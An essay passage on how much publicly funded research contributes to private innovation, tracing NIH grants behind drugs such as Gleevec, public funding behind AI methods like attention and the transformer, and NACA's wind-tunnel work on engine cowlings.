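If we charge all the research on a drug target to the first drug for that target, the NIH appears to spend roughly as much as companies. This is a reasonable way to work out how much the public had spent before anyone had a drug to sell. For the average cost of a drug, it makes more sense to divide the research among all the drugs for that target, and the NIH then spends between a quarter and a little under half as much as companies. If we count only human trials, the NIH spends about a tenth as much.

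With interest at 10.5% a year, the NIH's cost for the first drug on a new target rises to $2.96 billion. From figures like this, Galkina Cleary and colleagues conclude that drug development would have cost industry more than twice as much without the NIH's spending. That assumes companies would have paid for all the same research, when they would more likely have skipped much of it and developed fewer drugs.

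A search for a target's name also finds research that contributed nothing to the drug, which makes the NIH's share look too large. But it misses general tools such as gene cloning, and it leaves out grants from before 2000, which would be the ones that mattered most for a drug like Gleevec. We don't know which error is bigger.

The NIH's contribution looks even smaller when measured by patents. Very little of the NIH money behind new drugs leads to patents that keep competitors off the market, according to *NIH funding for patents that contribute to market exclusivity*. *The Relative Contributions of NIH and Private Sector Funding* also uses patents to connect grants with products, but measures private money by reported deals such as share sales and acquisitions. Counting only these deals leaves out much of what companies spend on their own research, so it probably understates private funding.

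*Spending on Phased Clinical Development of Approved Drugs* (Zhou, Jackson and Ledley, 2023) traces $8.1 billion of NIH funding to published trials of 387 drugs. This was 3.3% of all the NIH funding it could connect to those drugs. The NIH spent about a quarter as much as companies on phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety in small groups, but only about 4% as much on phase 3 trials, the large and expensive tests of whether a drug works.

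Even a tenth may be too high, because Zhou and colleagues averaged the NIH's spending on each phase only over the drugs for which it had funded trials in that phase. Spread over all 387 drugs, the NIH's $8.1 billion is about $21 million each, or less than 5% of what companies spent. The company figures also leave out chemistry and manufacturing work (Fierce Biotech, *Industry, not NIH, fronts most of the cash for clinical trials*).

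### What an extra $10 million produces

We can't tell whether companies would have found the same drugs without public research by adding up past public spending. Comparing well-funded fields with poorly funded ones doesn't settle this either, because the NIH and companies may both put money into a field that looks promising. The effect of public funding would be easier to measure if the NIH gave out some of its grants at random. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the NIH's rules come close to doing this.

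A panel of scientists who specialise in a topic, such as cell signalling, scores each grant application and ranks it against the others the panel has received. An institute that specialises in a disease, such as the National Cancer Institute, then has to fund the applications in its field in order of the ranks their panels gave them, until its money runs out.

An application's chances therefore depend partly on what else its panel reviews. A good cancer proposal ranks lower if the same panel receives several excellent diabetes proposals, even though the cancer institute would never have paid for those.

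Azoulay and colleagues illustrate this with an example of the ten cancer applications closest to the cut-off, five above it and five below. Five are about cell signalling and five are about tumour physiology. The two groups have the same average score and rank, and each application is for $2 million. If chance decided which applications were funded, each topic would get $5 million on average. In this case, two cell-signalling applications and three tumour-physiology applications succeed, so cell signalling gets $4 million and tumour physiology gets $6 million. The extra $1 million for tumour physiology is a "windfall" unrelated to the quality of its applications.

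In the actual analysis, they used 25 applications on each side of the cut-off and adjusted for differences in scores and ranks. They had data on 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005. The windfalls looked random. A topic that received one was no more likely than other topics to have received one the year before, and windfalls were unrelated to the rest of the topic's funding.

They then counted every company patent up to 2012 that cites papers on similar subjects, whoever paid for the papers. If public research only replaced private research, extra NIH money would leave this total unchanged. Counting only patents that cite NIH-funded papers could have missed this crowding out, since a company may cite a public finding that it would otherwise have made itself.

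An extra $10 million led to 2.7 more private patents, or about one for every two to three grants. (Drafts of the article gave other figures: 3.1 in NBER's *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), a digest from an American economics institute, and later 2.3.)

The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.37 and a 95% range from about zero to 5.3. A second calculation used all the differences in funding between topics, not just the windfalls, and gave 3.6 patents with a standard error of 0.81. This estimate is more precise but more open to the objection that money follows promising topics. Together, the two results are good evidence that NIH funding increases private patenting and doesn't simply displace company research.

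More than half of the additional patents were mainly relevant to diseases other than the one the grant was meant for. This fits Nelson's argument about unexpected results, because a company that worked on only one disease would have had little use for many of the discoveries.

But few patents lead to drugs. Even after 20 years, less than 5% of NIH grants had produced research cited by a patent on an approved drug. Azoulay and colleagues' estimates imply that $10 million in NIH grants leads to 0.054 extra patents on approved drugs. Each drug has about eight patents, so that is about 0.007 of a drug, or one extra drug for every $1.5 billion. This is about twice the linkage study's $711 million, partly because it includes the cost of grants that didn't contribute to a drug, while the linkage study counts only research connected to an approved drug.

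At average lifetime sales of $3.47 billion per drug, each NIH dollar would generate about $2.34 in drug sales. Sales are a poor measure of the public's gain because they leave out development costs and any benefit to patients beyond the price. Ouellette (2018), in *What Is the Payoff from Public R&D Investments?*, adds that the true return could be higher if companies often use research they don't cite, or lower if they often cite papers that didn't influence them.

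### If the NIH had been 40% smaller

The Trump administration proposed cutting the NIH budget by nearly 40% for 2026. Azoulay, Matthew Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat responded with an article in *Science* in September 2025, *What if NIH funding had been 40% smaller?* They took the NIH's priority rankings for grants from 1980 to 2007 and labelled the lowest-ranked 40% "at risk", because a smaller NIH would probably have rejected them. They looked for these grants in the patents on 557 drugs that the FDA approved from 2000 to 2023. All were small-molecule drugs, which are compact chemicals that patients can often take as pills.

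Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025) gives the counts:

| Link between the drug's patents and NIH research | Any NIH grant | At-risk grants |
|---|---|---|
| A patent acknowledges a grant | 40 drugs (7.2%) | 14 drugs (2.5%) |
| A patent cites a paper that a grant paid for | 331 drugs (59.4%) | 286 drugs (51.3%) |

More than half of the drugs had a link to at-risk research. This result made headlines, but it does not mean that half of the drugs would be missing without that research.

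Part of the reason is that the more NIH-funded papers a drug's patents cite, the more likely they are to include an at-risk one by chance. Suppose at-risk grants paid for 40% of NIH-funded papers, and companies cited these papers at random. If a drug's patents cite one NIH-funded paper, the chance that it is at risk is 40%. If they cite four, the chance that at least one is at risk is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. With ten papers, it is more than 99%. Of the 331 drugs whose patents cite NIH-funded papers, 286 (86%) have patents that cite an at-risk one. We would expect a similar share if each drug's patents cited several papers, whether or not any of the papers was essential.

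A citation also doesn't show that the drug depended on the paper. Patents cite papers as background, or to explain how an invention differs from earlier work. Even if a paper did matter, another scientist might have made the same discovery a few years later, or the same scientist might have found the money elsewhere. The *Science* paper makes a similar point, according to MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*, so it also counts the drugs for which at least 25% of the patents' citations were to at-risk research. There were 65 of these, or 11.7%.

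That threshold is a rough guide at best, because one paper out of 20 could be the discovery that made the drug possible, and ten out of 20 could all be background.

The counts can also be too low. They leave out vaccines and other biological drugs, grants made after 2007, and scientists who trained on an NIH grant and then joined a company. They also leave out research that influenced a drug through other papers. Good Science Project gives the example of the first treatment to use CRISPR gene editing, for sickle cell disease. Its patents do not cite the 1992 research by Francisco Mojica that eventually led to CRISPR.

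Acknowledgements are an especially narrow measure because they cover only inventions that came directly out of a grant. An earlier study, starting from grants, found the same pattern: 8% of NIH grants led directly to a patent, while 31% produced a paper that a company's patent cited. Sampat reports these figures in *Taking Stock*, a review of the economics of NIH funding. He co-wrote several such studies, but he describes them as "descriptive accounting exercises" and says that economists still need to check what citations really measure.

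Drugs linked to the lowest-ranked 40% of grants, the ones at risk under a smaller NIH, were no less valuable than other drugs, according to Times Higher Education's *'Alternative history' shows half of drugs affected by smaller NIH*. Reviewers' scores do predict how many papers and patents a grant will lead to, according to research that Sampat describes, but a smaller NIH could not have counted on losing only the minor drugs.

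### How long a cut takes to reach patients

The Congressional Budget Office estimated the effects of a smaller change, a permanent 10% cut in NIH grants for preclinical research outside the agency. The number of drug candidates ready for human trials would fall gradually and be 4.5% lower after 12 years. A drug takes another seven years, on average, to get from its first human trial to approval. The office expects about 44 new drugs a year without the cut, which would reduce the total by one in the first decade, nine in the second and 20 in each decade after that.

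This forecast assumes that the lost candidates would have been as likely to succeed as any others, which may be wrong. Sampat describes a study by Margaret Blume-Kohout, who found that more NIH funding for a disease led to more early trials but had no clear effect on late ones. If the candidates that extra funding produces tend to fail, a cut would prevent fewer new drugs than forecast. The office also did not estimate how companies would respond, and it declined to extend the results to cuts of 35% or more, because the largest recent cut was 5%.

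The delay varies between fields and may be getting shorter. Azoulay and colleagues found that about 20% of NIH grants from the early 1980s were linked to a patent within ten years, compared with nearly 40% of those from the early 1990s. That could mean research is reaching companies faster, or only that people now patent their discoveries at an earlier stage.

The long delay between research and new drugs also makes public research easy to cut. A government saves the money immediately, while nearly all of the lost drugs would have taken more than a decade to appear. According to Clinical Leader (2026), Congress's response kept the damage in this case much smaller than the original proposal threatened, though funding delays still did some harm.

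### Why public research works well for drugs

A delay of 15 or 20 years matters less in medicine than in many industries because the facts don't go out of date. The BCR-ABL protein works the same way now as it did in 1982. Successful drugs also stay in use for a long time, and doctors have used imatinib and its successors for about 25 years. Drug research can therefore meet the timing condition even though it is slow.

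Early experiments are also cheap enough for public budgets. The average NIH grant in Azoulay and colleagues' data was $1.6 million, while the phase 3 trials of a single drug cost companies an average of about $300 million. The research behind a new target is expensive in total, but it is split into hundreds of projects, each small enough for one university laboratory. The NIH can pay for many without knowing which will matter. This would be much harder if the smallest useful experiment cost as much as a phase 3 trial.

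University scientists can do this work without a company's permission because they can study cells, animals and patients directly. They publish the results, and company scientists know enough biology to use them. Lydon and Matter's team used the discovery of BCR-ABL without having to buy it.

Publication alone would not have been enough to get Gleevec to patients, because a company that pays for trials needs some protection from rivals who would copy the drug as soon as it proved to work. Ciba-Geigy could get that protection by patenting imatinib, while everyone else remained free to study the protein and look for other ways to block it.

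Drugs also meet the incentive-gap condition, for the reasons Nelson and Arrow gave. Companies have more reason to pay for finding a molecule, which they can own, than for discovering its target, which rivals can also use.

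## Publicly funded ideas in AI, then and now

AI models are harder to trace to public grants than drugs. Companies don't file a list of the patents behind a model, and they take many of their methods from published papers without paying for a licence. But AI papers name their funders too, so we can follow an idea from one paper to the next. Attention, a method central to most modern language models, is a good one to follow.

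### From attention to the transformer

In the early 2010s, researchers began to translate text with pairs of neural networks. One network compressed a sentence into a list of numbers, and the other produced the translation from that list. The method did badly on long sentences because the list was the same length no matter how long the sentence was.

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a separate list of numbers for each word of the original. Before writing each word of the translation, the second network gives every original word a weight, and the weights add up to 1. It then works from the weighted average:

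cᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ hⱼ

Here hⱼ is the list for original word j, aᵢⱼ is that word's weight when the network writes word i of the translation, and cᵢ is the average. This helps in translating "the man" into French, because "the" could become *le*, *la*, *les* or *l'*, and the network has to use "man" as well as "the" to choose *l'*. It learns the weights from translated sentences.

Attention raised the score on a standard English-to-French test from 17.8 to 26.8 BLEU points (a measure, from 0 to 100, of how closely a translation matches a human one). Older phrase-matching software still scored 33.3, so attention was a promising idea but not yet a better product.

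Most of the funding was public. Bahdanau and colleagues thank Canada's research council for science and engineering, the Canada Research Chairs programme, two public computing networks, and CIFAR, an institute with both government and private donors. Bahdanau also thanks a private company. More than half of the 850 million words of training text they started from came from the European Parliament and the United Nations, whose translators had produced them for other purposes.

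Three years later, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer. Earlier networks read a sentence one word at a time, so the calculations for the tenth word had to wait for the ninth. The transformer has attention but no word-by-word reading. Each word gets three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The network compares a word's query with the keys of the other words, turns the results into weights, and averages the values:

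Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, d is the length of each key, and softmax turns any set of numbers into weights that add up to 1. During training, a computer can do this for every word at once, which suits graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most AI researchers use.

Vaswani and colleagues did the work at Google and acknowledged no outside funder. They cited the 2014 paper for attention and trained their model on translation data from the same public collection. So public money paid for much of the work on attention, and Google paid for the design that made very large models practical.

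Someone would probably have developed attention without the Canadian grants, though perhaps later. Alex Graves had used a similar weighting method to generate handwriting in 2013, and researchers at Google built their own translation network in 2014.

A university could also have afforded the transformer's main experiment. The final training run for the larger model took 3.5 days on eight GPUs, or 672 GPU-hours. But one member of the team also tested "countless model variants", according to the paper, and that search is much harder to pay for from a grant.

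### DARPA and neural networks

American public funding for machine learning goes back much further. *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020) describes what the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's agency for ambitious research, has funded since 1971. That year it gave researchers five years to build a system that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. It set accuracy targets but did not prescribe a method.

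One team at Carnegie Mellon University built a system using hidden Markov models, which learn from recordings how likely one sound is to follow another. Its successor beat the targets within the five years, although it only had to understand five speakers. Speech researchers used hidden Markov models for decades afterwards.

DARPA was less consistent about neural networks. After a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, federal funding for them dried up for about 15 years. DARPA resumed funding in 1988 with a two-year programme, which it extended to eight years. Its funding then fell off again until 2009, when it started a programme on deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. Three years later, a deep network won an image-recognition contest by a large margin, and large companies began to invest heavily.

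Two researchers who thank DARPA for its support wrote this history of successes, though they mention some disappointments, such as the specialised neural-network chips of the early 1990s, which ordinary processors soon overtook. A programme that started three years before a breakthrough did not necessarily cause it. The clearest example of a resulting product is Siri, Apple's voice assistant, which came from a company that some of DARPA's researchers founded after a programme on office assistants.

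### Public money in AI patents

Iori, Martinelli and Mina (2021), in *The direction of technical change in AI*, looked for the effect of public money across the whole field. They collected 114,670 AI patents that the US patent office granted from 1976 to 2019. The government had directly funded or owned only about 3% of them, and the Defense Department was by far the largest supporter.

They measured a patent's influence by counting chains of citations. A chain starts at one of the oldest patents in the network, moves to a patent that cites it, and continues until it reaches one of the newest. A patent's score is the number of chains that pass through it. If three chains lead to a patent and four lead on from it, the score is 3 × 4 = 12. A patent with few citations can therefore score highly if one of the patents citing it led to many others. For example, two patents on hidden Markov models,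 from AT&T and IBM, received fewer than 200 citations in thirty years but are on the main route to modern speech recognition.

After adjusting for field and stage of development, Iori and colleagues found that government-backed patents scored 224% higher than others. The difference shrank as the field matured. It was also larger for patents owned by federal agencies than for those owned by contractors and universities.

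The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Pairing each government-backed patent with a similar private one gave the same pattern. Another check, using changes in defence research, which depend more on geopolitics than on the promise of AI, found an effect in the same direction. But under the formula Iori and colleagues use elsewhere, that check leads to the absurd conclusion that public funding multiplies a patent's score by more than 10¹⁷.

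Ordinary citation counts suggest the opposite, since government-backed patents received fewer citations than others. Iori and colleagues think this is because citation counts miss long-run influence. That is plausible, but chain counts are also biased. They multiply at every step, so they favour patents in crowded areas such as speech recognition, where the Defense Department was an early funder. The patent data also end in 2019, before most of the growth in large language models.

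### Who writes the papers and who trains the models

Universities still produce most AI papers. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks, and classified each paper by its senior author's institution. Academic institutions produced 4,851 papers and companies 1,425, although Google and Microsoft each produced more than any single university.

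Governments also seem to fund much of this work. Of the papers that named a type of funder, 85.5% named a government. But only about 15% of papers gave funding details, and researchers with public grants may be more likely to do so because their grants require it.

Companies, by contrast, produce most of the notable models themselves. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, uses a list of models that the research group Epoch AI selects for their performance, historical importance or citations. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 92%. Universities produced one on their own and five with companies.

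The two counts are compatible because most papers don't require training a new model from scratch. In Hao and colleagues' sample, only 13% of papers were about pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training. The rest were about adapting finished models or how they behave in use. Among accepted papers that reported their equipment, the median was four GPUs, half as many as were used for the transformer's final run in 2017.

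Academic researchers mostly study models that companies have trained. We can't tell from the number of papers whether companies find the results useful. Citations are a slightly better guide. According to Stanford HAI, 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2022 came from companies, compared with 6 in 2024. This could mean that academic work has become more influential, but companies may also have stopped publishing their best results.

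### Which innovations made training more efficient

Better methods have greatly reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance, by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023 according to a widely used estimate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which methods were responsible.

Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers and swapped older components back in one at a time, such as an earlier way of marking word order. If the model with the older component needed 1.5 times as much compute to reach the same performance, they counted the newer component as a 1.5-fold gain in compute efficiency. Most gains were less than 2-fold, and they overlapped. All the changes they tested together, including the switch to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with 21.7-fold if the separate gains had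 multiplied.

That is far from 22,000. The gap seems to exist mostly because some gains grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the standard networks for text before 2017, at several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a gain of about 77 times.

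For 2023 budgets, they divide the total gain as follows. The gains multiply, so the shares are shares of the logarithm.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the explained gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Other changes they included | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

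The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the original estimate. Better training data and many small improvements could explain the difference, or the original estimate may be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that it is about ten times too high, which would be enough to explain the whole difference.

The figure of 352 depends on extending a trend from models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to models thousands of times larger. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the trends 25% larger or smaller, the two largest changes still accounted for most of the explained gain. Someone might also find better settings for LSTMs, which few people have tried to scale up.

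Both of the large gains came from company papers. Google introduced the transformer in 2017, and DeepMind, which Google owns, found a better balance between model size and data in 2022. But the study can't separate what Google added in 2017 from the earlier idea of attention, because the LSTMs in the comparison had no attention. Part of the 352 therefore came from the publicly funded work on attention in 2014, but we don't know how much.

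The same idea has also become more valuable as companies have spent more on compute. This is a good argument for public research in an industry with large private budgets, although it only applies to ideas that work at scale.

### What small experiments can and cannot find

Suppose a new method halves the compute needed in a small experiment, and its advantage doubles with each tenfold increase in scale. At a million times the original scale, it would be 128 times as efficient as the old method. A researcher who tested it only at the smallest size would see a twofold gain, no better than the best of many minor improvements. Tests at three sizes, each ten times larger than the last, would show twofold, fourfold and eightfold gains and give the researcher a reason to continue.

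Small laboratories can therefore sometimes tell that a method will matter at scale, if they can afford a series of experiments. Gundlach and colleagues did so with funding from foundations and Microsoft, using computers at MIT and its Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research centre.

But the trend can be misleading. In 2020, OpenAI researchers ran experiments to work out how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data. They recommended too little data, partly because their models were too small. DeepMind corrected the error two years later using larger models. Academic researchers then helped explain why the two companies had disagreed, and didn't need a frontier budget to do so.

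Some methods may perform worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. A university would probably abandon such a method, and a company might too, but only the company could afford to test it at large scale.

Small experiments are more reliable for testing improvements that don't depend on scale, and a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training) seems to be one of these. If a company spends $1 billion on training, an optimiser that makes training 1.5 times as efficient saves it about $330 million. But a company that could save that much has a strong reason to look for better optimisers itself.

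### Secrecy and automated research

Publicly funded research clearly contributed ideas to AI, but it may no longer be able to. Leading companies publish much less about their models than Google did in 2017. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data or training time of several of their most expensive models, according to Stanford HAI. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and released it as open source for only four. An academic may therefore spend a year on a problem that a company has already solved.

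*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) concludes that universities can't compete at the frontier and should concentrate on evaluating research, preserving reliable knowledge and acting as a counterweight to companies. It opens with the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, half of which went to two DeepMind researchers for predicting the shapes of proteins. This example is weaker than the paper suggests, because the other half went to David Baker of the University of Washington, and DeepMind trained its system on protein structures that scientists, many of them publicly funded, had spent decades measuring and sharing.

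AI companies are also automating their own research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October, agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users. OpenAI still considers people central to its research, according to Udinmwen's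 *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

This help is expensive. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. At the median rate, the average NIH grant described in the previous section, $1.6 million, would cover one researcher's AI use for less than three years, with nothing left for salaries. Universities can buy the same kind of help, but usually not as much of it, and companies can use their newest models before anyone else.

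Automation could also make public research more useful to companies. If agents can read thousands of outside papers and test the promising ideas in them, a company needs fewer people to find and apply the good ones. But the same agents could also come up with many of those ideas without the papers.

### Outside research that companies still use

Companies have continued to adopt methods from universities since the transformer. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford and the University at Buffalo published *FlashAttention*, which rearranges the attention calculation so that a GPU moves less data in and out of its memory and gets the same result faster. Their funders included the NSF and the NIH. Developers soon built the method into PyTorch, the software that many companies use to train models. Gundlach and colleagues' gains don't include FlashAttention, because it saves time and energy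 without reducing the number of calculations.

In 2023 another Stanford group published direct preference optimisation, a simpler way to train a model on people's choices between two answers. Meta used it for its Llama 3 models the following year. Keller Jordan and others developed the optimiser Muon in 2024 by competing to train a small model quickly, and in 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot used a version of it to train a model with a trillion parameters. Muon is stronger evidence for the value of small experiments than for the value of public funding, since it came largely from independent researchers.

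We know about these cases mostly because Meta and Moonshot publish many of their methods. A company that keeps its methods secret also conceals what it has borrowed, so there may be many more cases or very few.

The case for public money is stronger for research that companies have little reason to fund. To predict what will happen next, governments need to know how much of a company's progress came from compute and how much from better ideas, but the company gains nothing by telling the public. Companies also have little reason to build models for languages with few paying customers. The same is true of research into weaknesses that all companies' models share, because much of the benefit would go to competitors.

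Companies pay for a good deal of safety research, so the field as a whole doesn't belong on this list. Anthropic developed constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a set of written principles. Customers notice when a model misbehaves, so companies have a commercial reason to prevent it. Companies have less reason to develop tests that their own models might fail, or to study harms to people who are not their customers. A government that funds "AI safety" without specifying the kind of work may pay for research that companies would have done anyway.

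### A proof from a company's model

Even pure theory, which needs little equipment, is no longer done only at universities. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (October 2026), Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams disproved two assumptions that much of theoretical computer science relied on. The first was that no method could take many fewer than n² steps to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The second set a similar limit of n³ steps for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network.

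The new methods reduce the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, according to a note by Vassilevska Williams, and the two academics simplified and strengthened it.

The result has no obvious commercial use. For a list of a billion numbers, reducing the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps, even if the new method adds no overhead. Nelson and Arrow expected companies to neglect this kind of general knowledge, yet a company paid for it, perhaps because famous problems are a good test of a new model.

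Academics still contributed before and after the proof was written. University researchers had spent decades identifying these assumptions and showing how many other problems depended on them, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams later made the proof better and easier to understand. But they could improve it only because Anthropic shared it. A proof is also unusually easy to share, since a mathematician can check every step without access to the model that wrote it. If a company announced a discovery about how its largest model learns, outsiders would need the model, and perhaps the training data, to check it.

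### How basic AI research meets the five conditions

Uptake is the easiest condition to meet. AI companies employ many people who can understand a new paper, and they can often use a method without a licence, a factory or a regulator's approval. Google built the transformer three years after the paper that introduced attention, while Gleevec took 19 years from the discovery of the BCR-ABL gene. The main obstacle is that a small experiment may not convince a company to risk an expensive training run.

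Timing is also less of a problem than the 8 to 15 years in the productivity studies suggest. In Hao and colleagues' survey of researchers, the median project took about four months. Applying for a grant and publishing the results can add a year or more, and by then companies may have replaced the model the project studied. Public funders can reduce this problem by paying for methods and explanations that apply to many models, or by awarding grants faster.

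Governments can easily pay for theory and for thousands of projects with four GPUs each, but on current budgets they can't match companies' largest training runs. Companies now have more incentive to fund research that makes models cheaper or more capable, but they still have little incentive to fund research that mainly benefits competitors or the public.

Access is the weakest point. A biologist can study the BCR-ABL protein without Novartis's permission, but nobody outside an AI company can examine its unreleased model. Some companies release their models' parameters, and Meta's Llama models were the most widely used in Hao and colleagues' sample. Researchers can retrain these models or look inside them, but usually can't see the data and code used to create them. They also depend on companies continuing to release new ones.

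Fully open models are a partial substitute. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes the training data and code for its OLMo models. Stanford HAI reports that one of them matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters, which it attributes to careful selection of training data. Outsiders can use such a model to study the whole training process, but they can't be sure their findings apply to companies' larger, private models.

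## Shared facilities, from wind tunnels to public computing

Academics who want to experiment on large AI models need equipment that costs too much for one user to own, as aircraft and chip designers did before them. Governments have often dealt with this problem by running or paying for shared facilities, which are open to many outside users.

Designers use shared facilities such as wind tunnels to improve a product while they can still change it. In aviation, according to the National Academies' *U.S. Response to Changing Facility Requirements*, engineers calculate a design and then test a model of it in a wind tunnel. They compare the results with their predictions, correct the design or the calculations, and test again until the performance is good enough. In independent testing, a body that neither makes nor sells the product examines it so that buyers or regulators can judge it. The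 same tunnel could be used for both, but designers usually want to keep early results private, whereas independent testers work for people outside the company.

### Wind tunnels and the engine cowling

Congress founded the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) in 1915 and turned it into NASA in 1958. NACA's best-known early success involved the radial engine, whose cylinders stick out in a ring like the spokes of a wheel. Passing air cools the cylinders, but they also cause a lot of drag (air resistance).

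In May 1926 NACA invited manufacturers and military officers to its laboratory at Langley, Virginia. In the morning they saw a demonstration of its new Propeller Research Tunnel, which was 20 feet across, the largest wind tunnel in the world, and could hold a full-size engine and propeller. The local power stations couldn't supply enough electricity for it, so NACA ran it on two diesel engines from Navy submarines. Later that day, according to Hansen's *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling*, one guest asked how far a metal cover, or cowling, could extend over the cylinders before the engine overheated, and several others said they wanted to know too.

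Fred Weick, the engineer in charge of the tunnel, planned a series of ten cowlings, ranging from a bare engine to a completely covered one. He sent the plan to the manufacturers and the armed services, who approved it, and testing began in 1927. His team changed the designs step by step and measured the effect on temperature and drag. If an engine ran too hot, they altered the cowling until the engine cooled about as well as a bare one.

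The complete cover, No. 10, overheated some of the cylinders at first. The team solved this by controlling the airflow. Air entered through an opening at the nose, metal baffles guided it over the hottest parts, and it left through a slot at a slightly higher speed. The finished cowling reduced drag by 2.6 times as much as the best conventional one did.

Langley then fitted it to an Army aircraft, a Curtiss Hawk, whose top speed rose from 118 to 137 miles per hour. We can use these speeds to estimate the change in drag. The power needed to push an aircraft through the air rises roughly with the cube of its speed:

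P = k v³

Here P is power, v is speed and k depends on the aircraft's shape and size. If the engine delivered the same power in both flights, k fell to (118/137)³, or 64%, of its earlier value, so drag at any given speed was about 36% lower. This ignores the drag that comes from producing lift and any change in the propeller's efficiency. Mowery writes in *Federal Funding of Research and Development in Transportation* that the cowling cut airframe drag by nearly 75%, about twice what the flight test implies.

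NACA published the tunnel results in November 1928. It told the press that a cowling would cost about $25 per aircraft and could save the industry more than $5 million a year, which was more than Congress had given NACA in its entire history. In February 1929, a Lockheed aircraft with the new cowling set a non-stop record from Los Angeles to New York. NACA won the Collier Trophy, the main American aviation prize, for 1929.

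### How much credit NACA deserved

Hansen, whose history NASA published, thinks NACA deserved the prize but that its publicists claimed too much. Cruder cowlings already existed, and Hubert Townend at Britain's National Physical Laboratory developed a rival design, a ring around the cylinders, at the same time. The NACA cowling also had to suit the aircraft it was fitted to, and it would have worked much less well on some other models of the time than it did on the Hawk.

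NACA had a reason to exaggerate because it needed money for a larger wind tunnel. The agency's existence had also been under threat. President Hoover signed an order to abolish it in 1932, but Franklin Roosevelt's election put an end to the order.

Comparing the NACA cowling with a bare engine overstates NACA's contribution, because manufacturers could have used Townend's ring instead. A fairer comparison comes from the Martin B-10 bomber, which reached 195 miles per hour with the ring and 225 with the cowling. This is only one case, but it suggests that the tunnel work gave manufacturers a considerable improvement over what they would otherwise have had.

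Later tests in the same tunnel may have mattered just as much. When Langley put cowlings on a three-engine Fokker, those on the two engines under the wings didn't help. Weick's team tried 21 positions for the engine and found that it worked best directly in line with the wing, with the propeller well in front. NACA told the armed services and American manufacturers in confidence, which gave the manufacturers a lead of several months over their European rivals. After 1932 nearly all American airliners and bombers with radial engines on their wings, including the Douglas DC-3, had the engines in roughly this position.

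Trial and error eventually stopped producing clear answers. By 1933 the tunnel, which reached only about 100 miles per hour, was too slow to simulate a modern aircraft in level flight, and the measurements contradicted each other. Theodore Theodorsen, who led a small physics group at Langley, resolved the problem by measuring air pressure inside and outside the cowling. His group found that the early designs had let through far more cooling air than necessary, and the excess air added drag. Engineers at the aircraft maker Vought had already reached the same conclusion.

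Aircraft manufacturers built their own large facilities during the Second World War, and Mowery concludes that NACA's became less critical to them. But public funding for wind tunnels increased. A 1949 law authorised $136 million for a national set of tunnels and up to $100 million for an Air Force test centre. The National Academies treat the law as a precedent for the government paying the full cost of facilities that companies need to develop both commercial and military products.

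Sharing can still save money when companies own tunnels, because fewer of them repeat the same work. A subcommittee of NASA's advisory committee on aeronautics estimated that if NASA ended its aeronautics research and companies took over part of it, the companies would spend nearly $1 billion extra over ten years, in 1972 dollars, on duplicated programmes. The estimate came from NASA's own advisers and depends on guesses about how much companies would share, so it is weak evidence for the exact amount.

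### Winglets and the fuel-efficiency programme

After the 1973 oil embargo, NASA used its laboratories to help airlines save fuel. *The "Apollo" of Aeronautics* (Bowles, 2010) describes a ten-year programme that cost about $500 million and covered engines, lighter materials and the shape of aircraft. The senators who backed it argued that a new airliner already cost $1 billion to develop, so manufacturers couldn't afford to gamble on unproven technology. If a manufacturer succeeded, it would keep the results to itself.

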